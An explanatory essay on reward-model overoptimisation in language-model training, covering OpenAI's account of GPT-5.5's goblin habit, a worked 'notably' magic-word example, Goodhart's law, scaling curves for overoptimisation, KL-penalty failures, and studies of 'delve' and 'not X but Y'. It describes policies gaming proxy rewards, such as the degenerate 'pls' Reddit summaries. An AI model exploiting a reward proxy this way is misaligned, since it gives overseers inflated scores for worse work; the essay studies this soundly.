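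OpenAI's evidence for the loop is a search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't give a number or a proportion, and a large dataset would contain some legitimate uses of these words. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. These are harder to dismiss as coincidence, since few conversations would call for such unrelated creatures together.

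### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Withdrawing the personality could help immediately, because users could no longer select the prompt that produced the habit most strongly. The other two measures could only affect models that had not yet gone through the relevant training.

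GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in public use, but its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did, even with Nerdy answers excluded. The selected personality therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the habit must have reached GPT-5.5 through its training, by shared weights, reused answers or both.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words in Codex without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command for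 users who wanted to remove the instruction.

### How far the evidence goes

The account comes from the company that trained the models, and outsiders can't check it against the training data or the reward. It also leaves out the absolute rates. An increase of 175% could take a word from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from 1% of answers to 2.75%. The equal relative growth with and without the Nerdy prompt is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the Nerdy rate started many times higher, doubling both rates would add many times more goblins to the Nerdy answers.

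OpenAI doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can't attribute the case to PPO in particular. It also doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes human evaluators ranking the answers, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention them. The reward could equally have come from a language model instructed to look for playfulness. Knowing which it was would tell us whether the preference for goblins came from people or from an automatic judge.

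The evidence for transfer is the pair of parallel curves. They would be expected if the habit spread from Nerdy training, but a second reward that slightly favoured creature words everywhere, or a batch of examples full of goblins, could also raise both curves together. Training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, would distinguish these explanations. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment and says the evidence "suggests" transfer, which seems about right. The habit's concentration in Nerdy answers and the audit of the reward are good evidence that it began in Nerdy training, but the relative importance of shared weights and reused answers remains unknown.

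Users reported goblins in answers where they didn't belong. Mother Jones lists "because ovens are filthy little goblins" as one example. But the habit didn't spread to every kind of answer. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 some short questions, ten times each. Asked to name a creature starting with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" five times out of ten. None of the three newest models mentioned goblins when asked an open-ended question about fantasy and adventure.

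The post's author took this as evidence against blaming RLHF and leaned towards a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. But the questions asked for a single word or a topic of conversation, while the reward had favoured creatures in metaphors, so the test is weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation. A reader of the post suggested that Codex might instead be using "gremlin" correctly, since the word is old technical slang for a mysterious fault. OpenAI's published counts don't separate such uses from the misplaced ones.

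## Why does stronger optimisation make the correlation less reliable?

Before training, "notably" was three times as likely to appear in a careful answer as in a careless one (6% against 2%). If half of the policy's answers are careful and training can't change that, 75% of the answers containing the word are careful at first, so the word is useful evidence. At β = 0.2, it appears in 95% of careful answers and 86% of careless ones. That makes it only 1.11 times as likely to appear in a careful answer, and 52.5% of the answers containing it are careful. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.0004, and the word gives almost no information about whether an answer is careful.

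The reward model stays frozen during PPO, so it still adds 1.14 points for the word. At β = 0.2, the average score is almost one point higher after training than before, although the number of careful answers has not increased.

Training multiplies the odds of the word by the same factor in careful and careless answers, so the ratio between those odds stays at 3.13. The information is now in the word's absence rather than its presence. At β = 0.2, an answer without "notably" is careless 74% of the time. When only one answer in a pair has the word, the reward model is still usually right to prefer it, since it is the careful one in 75.8% of such pairs. However, such pairs make up only about 7 in 10,000 at β = 0.1. The credit for the word was a fair way to choose between two answers, but it fails as a measure of how good the policy's answers are overall.

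### Early gains and a ceiling

A policy can often write both careful and careless answers to the same prompt. Three quarters of the answers that contain "notably" are careful, so favouring answers with the word also favours careful ones. The last column of the table gives the share of careful answers in this case, starting from 50%.

| β | How many times likelier the word is in a careful answer | Careful share of answers with the word, if training can't change care | Careful share of all answers, if the policy can write both kinds |
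|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.00 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.77 | 73.5% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0004 | 50.0% | 75.0% |

Selecting answers by this word can't raise the share of careful answers above 75%, because only 75% of the answers that contain the word are careful. Best-of-N selection has the same limit, with a careful share of 61% at 16 samples per prompt and just under 75% at 100.

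A spurious correlation can therefore improve quality at first, before quality levels off. When the reward model overrates only one word, the score also levels off, at 1.14 points. The score can keep rising while quality stays flat if the reward model overrates many words.

### What turns a plateau into a decline

The answers in this example don't get worse than they were at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for policies that end up with a lower true reward than the policy they started from, so the plateau would not count as hacking under that definition.

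Quality declines only if there is some further harm. For example, the word may take the place of something useful. Suppose a careful answer is worth 1, a careless one is worth 0, and each "notably" lowers an answer's value by 0.05. Using it once per answer reduces the gain from 0.25 to about 0.20, and using it five times cancels the gain. If the reward model gives credit for every occurrence, as with the unlimited "Nietzsche" bonus, the policy's score keeps rising well past five uses. The policy may also produce text so unlike the preference data that the reward model's scores for it are close to arbitrary.

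All of this seems to have happened in an early OpenAI experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimised several policies against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences.

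The paper prints eight summaries written by a policy that had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. One, for a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "please pls halp". All eight contain "pls", three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and some version of "thoghtwise". Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

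"Pls" is a good candidate for a magic word. Many of these posts ask for advice, so a good summary often mentions the request, and "pls" is a very short way to do that. This explanation of its origin is a guess. The samples don't show how much "pls" raised the score, because it always appears with the other stock phrases. Scoring each summary with and without "pls" would measure its effect. The harm is clearer, because every stock phrase leaves less room for facts in a summary of fewer than 48 tokens.

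Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. Its rankings matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a supervised model, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the policy trained on human feedback. That policy had not been trained to score well on ROUGE, so a metric can evidently become unreliable just because the texts it compares have changed.

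### Goodhart's law, applied to one word

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018, and three of them apply directly to magic words. (The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone deliberately gaming the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for that.)

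*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a score is partly noise, and picking high scores picks some of the noise as well. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the credit for whatever magic words it happens to contain. If the two are independent and normally distributed, quality accounts for a fixed share of any lead in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{credit})}$$

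If the variance of the credits is a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better, or 80% of the difference in score. Expected quality therefore always rises with the score, but by less. Since Gao and colleagues observed a decline in quality, they conclude that something else must also contribute.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *causal* Goodhart as the case where the measure and the goal are correlated but changing one has no effect on the other. Care and "notably" are linked in this way. If the policy selects answers containing the word from those it would have written anyway, it also gets the extra care that tends to accompany the word, but inserting the word into a careless answer doesn't make that answer more careful. PPO can do both, because it makes the word's token more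 likely wherever it occurs.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy beyond the range in which the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. For example, if answers in the preference data use "notably" at most once, the score of an answer that uses it eleven times is an extrapolation. The "pls" summaries are probably another example, since hardly anyone writes like that.

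More recent work offers some support for the extremal explanation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 to identify reward-hacked answers, then examined their own reward model's internal representations of them. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers were outliers, far from the SFT model's answers, while normal answers from the trained policies stayed close. But GPT-4 may be more likely to flag strange-looking answers, which would make hacked answers seem more unusual than they are. An ordinary answer with one unnecessary "notably" might not be an outlier.

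### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure the rise and fall. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

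They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak to lose the whole gain. (The second formula can't be right very near the origin, where its slope is infinite.)

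Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original results, because a curve with two free constants can fit many datasets.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, α could be the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A modest fall in β has a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent in the peak's formula. With invented values, if α is 1 and β falls from 1/3 to 1/4, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400 and becomes twice as high.

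More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A real reward model can use additional data to get better at recognising quality. The reward model in the "notably" example could detect only the word, so doubling the data left the word's credit unchanged.

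Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this result and notes that it rests on two policy sizes.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a divergence of 10 nats means very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

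For magic words, the main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. It learned from human comparisons, and if those comparisons taught it to favour "notably", every additional "notably" would register as an improvement. The curves measure how far the proxies depart from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the same limitation. Researchers at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Two halves of one dataset would share most imbalances in wording, so both models could overrate the same word.

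### What later work confirms and corrects

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods, although these have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The curve's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

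Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy much further than about $\log M$ brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. The returns to data are also very slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

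The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. It fitted clearly better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The experiments used best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without PPO or human labels. Because PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently, $\log M$ can't be used directly as a limit for a PPO run.

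Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that this slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. However, Gao and colleagues calculated this from their fitted curve and hadn't tested it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and calculated that $k$ rounds have an advantage of $\beta d \log k$ over a single round of the same total length.

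*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why retraining should help. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the answers it was trained on. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be better, and training on even unlimited data of the old kind wouldn't produce it.

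However, retraining would not remove the credit for "notably". Suppose people compared 10,000 new pairs of careful and careless answers from the policy at β = 0.2. The word would appear only in the careful answer in about 1,337 pairs and only in the careless answer in about 427. The ratio is again 3.13, so the best-fitting credit is again 1.14. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' calculation, in which retraining has no effect on regressional Goodhart. Retraining should work better against answers that use the word eleven times, because raters would now see and reject them.

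Strong optimisation doesn't always make the score diverge from quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B using a reward equal to a judge model's estimated probability that an answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from the run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, and longer answers didn't get higher rewards. The run was short, and style has less influence on judgements of correctness than on judgements of open-ended conversation. Still, the result suggests that the decline in reliability depends on which features of an answer affect its score, as well as on how hard the policy is optimised.

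### When a KL penalty fails

The usual safeguard is to keep the policy close to the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that whether this safeguard can work depends on how common very large errors are. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one.

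With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and writing no better answers. Suppose the reference model writes answers overrated by 1,000 points once in a billion. A policy that writes them once in a thousand gains about a point on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Larger errors allow the same gain with less divergence. If errors of a million points occur once in $10^{18}$ answers, a policy that makes them once in a million also gains a point on average, with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats.

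If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a setting without language models. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, but if the errors have thicker tails than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores.

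A single magic word is harmless in this respect, because its credit is a fixed 1.14 points. Rewarding every occurrence could be more dangerous. If each repetition is less likely than the last by a constant factor, the tail is exponential, which still counts as light. But language models sometimes fall into loops where each repetition makes the next more likely, which could make the tail heavier, at least up to the maximum length of an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this for a magic word.

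Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences but found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Writing the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They tested two fairly small models and their search was limited, but the results suggest that the catastrophic case is not typical.

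The decline that Gao and colleagues observed then needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on answers within one point of average quality. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Still, answers scoring above 0, 1, 2 and 4 have an average quality of about 0.56, 0.74, 0.57 and 0.32. Selection helps at first, and then the top scores go increasingly to mediocre answers with large errors. (At still higher scores, average quality creeps back up towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which seems to be a mistake.)

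A magic word could produce this pattern if the reward model recognised excellent answers reliably but relied on wording to rank mediocre ones. This would not require a heavy tail, and a KL penalty would help only by stopping the policy near the peak.

The penalty can also fail when there is too little data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study DPO and several related methods that train on a fixed set of pairs. They describe a case with three possible answers, where the data cover the best answer well and a poor one hardly at all. With a probability of at least about 10%, the poor answer is preferred once by chance, and the trained policy ends up clearly worse than the best available one. This can happen even when the policy stays close to the reference model. The proof doesn't cover PPO, but a rare word that appeared in only one pair, and happened to be in the preferred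 answer, would be in much the same position as the poor answer.

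## Do "delve" and "not X but Y" come from reward models?

OpenAI could inspect the reward that led its models to mention goblins, but outside researchers can't inspect the training behind other chatbot habits, such as the word "delve" or sentences of the form "not X but Y". They have to rely on word counts, experiments with volunteers and tests on open models.

Four findings together would make a convincing case that a reward model caused a habit:

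1. Raters prefer answers with the feature to similar answers without it.
2. In minimal pairs, reward models give the version with the feature a higher score.
3. The feature becomes more common during preference training, after SFT has ended.
4. It stays rare if developers repeat the training without that credit.

The first finding isn't strictly necessary, because a reward model can also inherit a tendency to reward a word from the language model it was built on. The fourth matters most, because a word can spread during preference training by accompanying something else that is rewarded, such as a formal tone. Only removing the reward for the word itself would rule that out. The goblin case comes closest to a full attribution but lacks the fourth finding.

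*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) shows what the fourth test could look like, using deliberately planted traits. The researchers rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an SFT dataset to display a trait, such as overconfidence or one they called "Goblin Weave". For 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset, they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the trait. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked up each trait. When they repeated the DPO stage in ways that offset the reward for the trait, for example by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, the trait became much less common. None of the studies of "delve" or "not X but Y" below includes an experiment like this.

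### "Delve" and other single words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They looked for words that had spiked between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron") and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. They found 21 such words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

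Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants from India to test whether raters like words such as "delve". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of 30 papers, one with at least three of these words and one with none, and each participant compared five pairs. Excluding unreliable responses left 607 ratings. Participants chose the version without the words slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant.

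In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, significantly more than chance. In the remaining pairs, they showed no clear preference. The only direct test of "delve" therefore went against the first condition. But the test may have come too late to reflect the preferences of the raters who helped to train ChatGPT-3.5. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants already associated the word with AI, which those raters would have had no reason to do. The method also put the words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had to work "surpasses" into abstracts that didn't describe one thing surpassing another.

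The same study compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before post-training and one after SFT and RLHF. It measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The base model's entropy was 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while the chat model's was 1.05 and 0.89. Post-training therefore made ChatGPT's style more predictable to Llama 2, as it would if Meta's and OpenAI's training favoured similar wording. But entropy also fell by 35% on human abstracts, compared with 46% on ChatGPT's, so most of the change was not specific to ChatGPT's style. The comparison doesn't isolate the 21 words or separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

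In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words directly. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and had both continue the text. The Instruct version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version 4 times. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the Instruct version's text. Some of the largest increases, which include "radar", are unreliable. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, but in 2.3 million words a rate of 0.6 means only one or two occurrences. The Instruct version had been through both SFT and DPO, so the third condition remains untested.

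Juzek and Ward also ran a larger preference experiment. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how much more often Llama Instruct used its words than base Llama did. They discarded any version that contained one of the original 21 words, so the experiment did not test "delve". They chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but had very different scores. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often recruit raters there. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

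Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimates the share at 0.524 and reports a *z* of 33.2, but that *z* compares the share with zero when it should be compared with 0.5, the share expected by chance. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the share is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

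The word "nuanced" may have hidden a stronger preference for the high-scoring versions. A single use added 8.3 to a version's score, more than the high-scoring versions' average total of 7.2, so it strongly influenced which pairs Juzek and Ward selected. Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

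Even if the 52.4% is real, it corresponds to a credit of only about 0.10 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, shared among several words. Under the formula for the optimal policy, "underscore" needs a credit of 3.4β to become 29 times as common, which is 0.17 points for that word alone at β = 0.05. A preference this small could explain the increase only if β were lower, the reward signal exaggerated the preference, or SFT had already caused part of the increase.

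Neither study tested the words on a reward model, and scores for one-word answers don't fill this gap.

### "Rather than" in English

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted contrasts in research papers on natural language processing. "Rather than" increased from 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "not X but Y" increased much less, from 0.10 to 0.13. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, it used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words.

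The test of the first condition used four public preference datasets. The table shows how much an answer's odds of being preferred change when it contains each construction, after controlling for length. A value above 1 means raters tended to prefer answers with the construction.

| Dataset (rater) | "rather than" | "not X but Y" | "X, not Y" | "not only X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
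| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

People favoured answers with "rather than" more than the language models did. Their odds ratio of 1.24 would justify a reward of 0.22 points for the phrase, enough for a model to pick up the habit if β is small. But GPT-4o tended to reject answers with "not X but Y", so a reward model trained on its labels might learn to penalise that construction. The figures control only for length, and answers with "rather than" may also be more careful, like those with "notably".

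For the second condition, Zamaraeva and colleagues tested four Skywork reward models on 424 sentences from real papers. Each model saw the preceding sentence and a request for the next one, then scored the original sentence and a version without its "rather than" clause. Deleting the clause also removes information, so they had Claude Opus 5.5 write a replacement of the same length with no contrast. The table gives the average advantage of the original sentence in points.

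| Reward model | Over the sentence without the clause | Over the replacement clause | Over the replacement clause, 2019 sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.54 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.46 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

The replacement earned more than half of the gain from having any clause there, but the original still scored higher with all four models. At its smallest advantage, 0.26 points, the original would win 56% of comparisons, and at its largest it would win 76%. These are the best minimal pairs available for an English verbal tic.

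The 2019 sentences, which predate widespread AI writing, weaken the result. For them, the advantage over the replacement was clear in only two of the four models. A real effect would be harder to detect with only 90 sentences, but three of the four averages were also less than 60% of those for the full set. If the reward models favored the contrast itself, the date of the sentence shouldn't matter much, so they may be responding to something else in the 2026 sentences. The original and replacement clauses also differ in content, so one replacement per sentence can't isolate the effect of the contrast.

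Two annotators labelled uses as annoying or legitimate. Three of the four reward models gave a significantly larger gain to the clauses that one annotator found annoying, even after controlling for length. The other annotator was annoyed by different sentences, and the reward models showed no such difference for that annotator's labels.

The third condition isn't met in Tülu 3, the one English model where Zamaraeva and colleagues could check it. Tülu 3's developers have released copies from each stage of training, and the researchers had three of these copies write papers from the same 91 titles and abstracts. "Rather than" appeared in 14 papers after SFT, 18 after DPO and 16 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Its rate per 1,000 words was no higher at the end than after SFT. This is a small test, because the papers were short and the phrase was rare. But GPT-4o's labels in Tülu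 3's own preference data had slightly favoured "rather than" (1.09), and that wasn't enough to make the model use it noticeably more often.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as a collection of human texts did, though that collection contained only 38 examples. Peng and colleagues then asked whether the context called for the correction. They counted a use as optional if nothing had suggested X, or if the answer had already dealt with it. By this standard, 52.8% of 307 uses were optional and only 1.3% were actually defective. (A language model assigned the labels, and people then reviewed them.)

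They had five reward models score complete answers. One comparison changed "not X but Y" to "Y, not X". Among optional uses, three models preferred the original order in 68–77% of comparisons that weren't ties, a fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the new order. Because "Y, not X" is still a contrast, this comparison measures credit for word order. Keeping only Y is closer to a minimal pair for the construction itself. The table gives both results for versions that a separate language model had scored as equally good. It excludes ties and combines optional and necessary uses.

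| Reward model | Preferred the original to "Y, not X" | Preferred the original to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 of 46 (78%) | 39 of 57 (68%) |
| Skywork | 30 of 41 (73%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| OffsetBias | 38 of 52 (73%) | 29 of 55 (53%) |
| ArmoRM | 24 of 44 (55%) | 38 of 55 (69%) |
| InternLM2 | 16 of 44 (36%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |

In each column, three of the five models score the original higher, but the three differ between columns. Only FsfairX and Skywork score it clearly higher in both. This is evidence that some reward models overrate the construction, though InternLM2 would give a policy little extra reward for using it.

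Language models used as judges showed a similar preference. When the context gave no reason to mention X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred the version that kept it, with an average score of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1-sol's average was 0.52. Neither judge favoured the construction more when the context called for it. One answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title said that it was "not because he finally won", a view nobody had expressed. A judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

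Peng and colleagues also tracked the construction through the training of five open model families. It became more common after SFT in all five, and DPO increased it further in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families where they could test that stage. This is the only direct evidence here for the third condition. The SFT results are fragile, since leaving out truncated answers reverses the increase for OLMo 2.

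The preference data don't explain the increase under DPO very well. Preferred answers contained the construction 15% more often than rejected ones in Tülu 3's data and 27% more often in OLMo 2's, but it was so rare that the 15% difference comes from 86 answers against 75, out of about 272,000 pairs. After adjusting for length and the share of Chinese characters, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, neither significantly different from 1. The construction could have spread because it accompanied something else in the preferred answers.

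Ten of the twelve open models tested, counting each training stage as a separate model, used the "not X but Y" construction at most about half as often as people do. The commercial models use it often, but outsiders can't examine them at each stage of training as they can the open models.

### Pretraining, imitation and other explanations

Pretraining text is unlikely to fully explain "delve". In their first study, Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than research abstracts, news or Wikipedia did. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, though most samples had only about a million words. The Llama 3.2 comparison is stronger evidence against pretraining, because the base model rarely used words such as "underscore"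 even when it continued the same abstracts. Newer models may be different, because if they learn from papers published in 2026, their pretraining text will contain far more uses of "rather than".

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, suggests that promotional web pages are another source of lines such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", but doesn't measure their effect. Epanorthosis is the classical term for correcting oneself for emphasis. Boggia thinks RLHF is probably decisive, but calls this attribution "inferential" because it extends Juzek and Ward's findings about words to a whole construction. The essay's counts don't compare models before and after preference training.

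Those counts also fit poorly with a reward for the construction in every context. Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human speakers, but only 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. A reward model that always favoured it should have made it common in those answers too, since answering questions is much of what a chatbot does. This is only weak evidence, because neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

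Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a more serious rival explanation. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn accidental patterns from SFT data because developers assemble it from separate collections. If the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, for example, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code. They traced several misplaced behaviours in the finished Tülu 3 model to its SFT data and tested for causation by removing data. The patterns persisted through the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

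Reinforcement learning doesn't remove a phrase that has no effect on the reward, so a phrase's presence after RLHF is no evidence that a reward model scored it higher. When Juzek and Ward compared Llama's base and Instruct versions, they assumed that instruction tuning doesn't contribute to word overuse. Murray and colleagues' results make that assumption harder to accept, but the behaviours they describe are mostly kinds of response, such as refusing a request or contradicting the user, so they don't show that SFT produced "delve".

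SFT examples may also include answers from another developer's chatbot, whose habits the new model would copy. This might explain why recent Claude and GPT models both use "rather than" so much, although raters with similar tastes could have the same effect. Even if the habit was copied, it might have begun with the other developer's reward model. Testing this would require the SFT data for commercial models, which their developers haven't released.

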